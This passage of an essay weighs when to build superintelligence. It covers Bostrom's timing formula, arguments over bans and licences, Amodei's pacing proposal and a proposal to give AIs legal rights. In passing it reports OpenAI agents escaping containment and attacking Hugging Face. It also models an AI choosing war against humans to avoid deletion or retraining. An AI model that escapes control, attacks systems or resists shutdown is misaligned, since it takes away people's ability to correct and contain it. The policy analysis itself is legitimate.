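He then lets the launch wait while safety research reduces the danger by a fixed fraction each year. Let *p*₀ be the danger today, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the speed at which the danger falls. The delay that gives people the most years is

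*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

A result below zero means launching at once. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 2.5%, because people would have 40 years left on average if that rate stayed constant. But the world's population is young, and the actual rate is 0.76%. In his model, 22% of the people now alive would be dead in ten years. At the actual rate, about 7% would be. The next table applies his formula to a starting risk of 20%, first with his death rate and then with the actual one.

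| Yearly fall in the danger | Best delay at 2.5% | Best delay at 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The last column understates how many people would die during a long wait, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The best delay is therefore somewhere between the two columns. Still, when research removes 10% of the danger each year, much of the apparent urgency comes from Bostrom's simplified death rate.

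In both columns, as Bostrom points out, the longest delays occur when alignment research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. A campaigner who says that alignment research is getting nowhere is therefore giving people who care only about their own survival a reason to hurry, unless the danger is close to certain or the research can be sped up.

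### Whose lives the sum counts

The result depends heavily on how many deaths a superintelligence would prevent. If it prevented only a tenth of them, a year's delay at a 20% risk would have to reduce that risk by just 0.06 percentage points to be worthwhile. In Bostrom's comparison of launching now with never launching, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 33% if superintelligence adds 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360.

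Weaker AI might also save many of the same people. Kaplan warned in Persuasion that a ban could block systems able to design vaccines against engineered viruses. This is a serious drawback of a broad ban, such as one on all large training runs, but a smaller one if the ban exempts medical AI. Bostrom himself gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for a safe launch would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years at today's rate.

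Counting future generations affects the calculation more than anything else. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves them out, but when he posted it on a forum he stressed that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider them. If most of the value at stake lies in people not yet born, the deaths during a year's delay hardly affect the total. The main danger of waiting is then that a nuclear war or a pandemic ends humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and the risk from building superintelligence now is 20%, a year's delay would need to lower the 20% by only 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile.

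Even this view doesn't favour waiting for perfect safety. Once delay adds more risk from other threats than research removes from AI, waiting longer makes extinction more likely. Binder, who models this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

People now alive also have different interests. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, so if launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, she gains from waiting a year if that risk falls by 0.06 percentage points. For an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the risk would have to fall by 8.9 points. Bostrom adds that the poor and the sick have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain, so giving them priority would mean launching sooner.

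The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses to take the risk, while whoever launches a superintelligence imposes it on eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for haste abhorrent. He is 58, and he worries that the race Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* encourages will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom replies to critics of the paper that the interests of existing people may be one part of a fuller ethical view, and that it helps to work out each part separately.

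### Building first and pausing afterwards

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then test it directly in a controlled setting and use its abilities in their work.

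Pausing between building a superintelligence and deploying it protects people only if the finished system can't deploy itself. OpenAI's test environment failed to contain agents far less capable than that. Researchers may not need to build a superintelligence to learn something useful, because they can already study models that deceive and hack.

### Thiel's objection

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, thinks an authority able to stop AI would be more dangerous than AI itself. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he put this in biblical terms, saying the Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising to prevent it.

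Thiel's argument doesn't depend on his theology. If a single laboratory anywhere could destroy the world, a ban would have to cover every country. Its enforcer would have to monitor how people use their computers and overrule any government that protected them. National tyrannies have ended through defeat in war, pressure from abroad or the flight of their subjects. A world authority would have no rivals and people would have nowhere to flee, so a bad one might last forever. Thiel also thinks technology has already stagnated, so he sees less benefit in slowing it further.

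Others also worry that a ban could lead to authoritarian control, though they don't invoke the Antichrist. At a New York Times DealBook event in November 2026, Hendrycks called for a pause on training the most advanced models. The neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could backfire.

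Supporters of a ban answer that arms control has never needed a world government. Under Miotti's plan in Persuasion, countries would police their own companies and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders. He points out that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was politically impossible too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors but no army, and its members have kept their own courts and elections.

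This is a good answer as long as superintelligence requires enormous data centres. Inspectors can watch a few hundred buildings without reading anyone's messages. But as training methods improve, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers too, and the system would start to resemble the one Thiel fears. A treaty could meet part of his objection by stating which kinds of surveillance it will never permit, even if that makes the ban fail sooner.

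Thiel's argument against a ban also applies to superintelligence itself. A government or company with an obedient superintelligence could become the kind of authority he describes, with no rival able to restrain it. He would have to show that a ban is more likely to produce a permanent tyranny than the race to build superintelligence is.

### Other ways a pause could go wrong

Bostrom also lists less dramatic dangers. A ban with an exemption for national security would move the work from companies to the military, where fewer people could see it and a coup would be easier. If chips and methods kept improving during a pause, several years of progress could arrive at once when it ended. A pause that came too early might look pointless, and people would be less willing to accept another when they needed one.

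A temporary ban could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who plans to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today". If the officials in charge are always healthy enough to prefer another decade of safety research, each group may postpone the launch in turn.

Bostrom therefore prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its head start to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority, and it ends when a competitor catches up. That also limits what it can do, because he estimates the leader's advantage at a few months.

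### Tegmark and Ball

In November 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, debated the institute's Statement on Superintelligence with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan and later joined OpenAI. According to the transcript in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark began by defending a prohibition but soon described something closer to a licence.

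Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI", modeled on the American agency that approves medicines. Instead of defining superintelligence, the law would list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Companies would have to convince independent experts that their system was safe enough before they could release it. He compares this with the rule that a nuclear plant's designers must calculate, before they build it, that it would melt down less than once in 10,000 years on average.

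His main example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. It actually harmed roughly 10,000 children, and nearly all of them were outside the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug. The actual history makes a better case for requiring approval in advance than his version did.

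Ball thinks a ban based on any legal definition of superintelligence would prohibit things people want. He imagines a model that has solved all the open problems in mathematics, reasons about law better than any lawyer and speeds up AI research. He guesses that such a model will exist by about 2030 and won't threaten anyone. He adds that aviation regulators check specific statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than asking the company to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent statements are for a system that can do almost anything.

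Ball also expects people whose jobs or profits are at risk to use a licensing agency to protect themselves. A panel that included union representatives might block a safe and useful model because it would put people out of work. Since somebody has to build parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, a ban would leave the research to one approved group, possibly a cartel of governments. He prefers letting courts award damages, developing technical standards from experience, and controlling physical bottlenecks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

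Tegmark asked whom a company would pay in damages if everyone was extinct. Ball conceded that damages don't work for the worst disasters, but he considers those very unlikely. He put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if nobody regulates. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball later wrote that he had made up his number on the spot because he doesn't find the concept serious. Taken literally, Ball's figure implies that even a one-year delay that removed the whole danger would lead to more deaths than it prevented, while Tegmark's implies that almost any progress in reducing the danger would justify the wait.

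Ball and Tegmark differed less in their proposals than in their forecasts. Ball said he wouldn't worry about the outcome if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, although he wouldn't support such a law. Tegmark said he would be happy to start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the government. Much of their remaining disagreement was about whether a regulator with that narrow task would keep to it.

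Ball also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities gives his view some support. But caution about releases doesn't prevent a company from losing control of its systems during testing, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

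Approval before release would come too late for a system that can outcompete people, since it might escape while its makers prepared the application. A licence would have to cover training and internal use, and officials would have to grant it in small steps, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If they refused every step that might lead to superintelligence until somebody could show it was controllable, the licence would amount to a conditional prohibition. Officials also couldn't recall a dangerous system if they approved it by mistake. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Tegmark was still asking for the agency he proposed in September 2026.

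### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei offers a third course in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. They can learn a lot from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

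Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but Trump rejected it and China called it a "Cold War playbook". China had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it, as The Indian Express explains in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

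On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if its safety and security work wasn't ready (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that makes this wait about 60 to 90 days and lets officials block the training, internal use or release of a model that fails to meet safety standards.

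By the calculation above, a six-week delay to superintelligence would be justified at a 20% risk if it cut that risk by 0.07 percentage points. If a full year's delay cut the risk from 20% to 10%, which is one way to read "greatly reduce", the reduction would be about 16 times what was needed to justify the delay. Amodei's reasoning therefore supports a much longer delay than the one he has announced. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes AI can be built safely.

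The first of these reasons doesn't count against a pause that China also observes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause, and says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely. Zvi also doubts that the proposed audits would be effective, since a company could write its risk report to satisfy the law without revealing much.

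Slower development helps most before anyone builds a system that can outcompete people, because it gives researchers time to learn how to align such a system and gives workers and governments time to adjust. Once an uncontrollable system exists, a 14-day wait offers no protection, especially as Anthropic will still use models it judges safe for security research during that time. Even with slower development, people might still lose their leading role, only a few years later. Yudkowsky would prefer to use the time to enhance human intelligence, which would at least aim at a different result.

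### Giving AIs something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider what to do if alignment fails. They argue that people should give AI systems with their own goals the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Current law lets people switch off or retrain an AI whose goals they dislike, so the AI has little to gain from peace. People know this, and each side therefore has a reason to strike first.

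A simple calculation shows how rights could help. Suppose an AI values victory over humanity at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting is worth 100 times its chance of winning. If peace is worth only 5, because its owners will probably delete it, the AI fights whenever its chance of winning is above 5%. If it can earn and keep money and spend it on its goals, peace might be worth 60, and it fights only when its chance is above 60%. Salib and Goldstein prefer trade to a bare promise not to switch AIs off, because both sides lose something whenever they end a profitable relationship.

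The proposal could fail with a superintelligence able to overpower every government. Such a system might have a 99% chance of winning a war, and then it would accept only a peace worth 99. Peace might be worth that much if fighting would destroy most of what the system wanted, or if people kept producing things it couldn't get more easily without them. Thompson's model of trade also relies on the second condition. If peace were worth less, the system's rights would give it no reason to avoid war.

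Giving AIs property rights could also let them outcompete humans sooner, without violence. An AI allowed to own land, hire staff and run thousands of copies of itself could legally buy the resources people need, and those rights would be hard to take back. The proposal is more promising for AIs that could do great damage but would probably lose a war with humans. Such an AI has something to gain from a bargain, and courts could still hold it to the terms.
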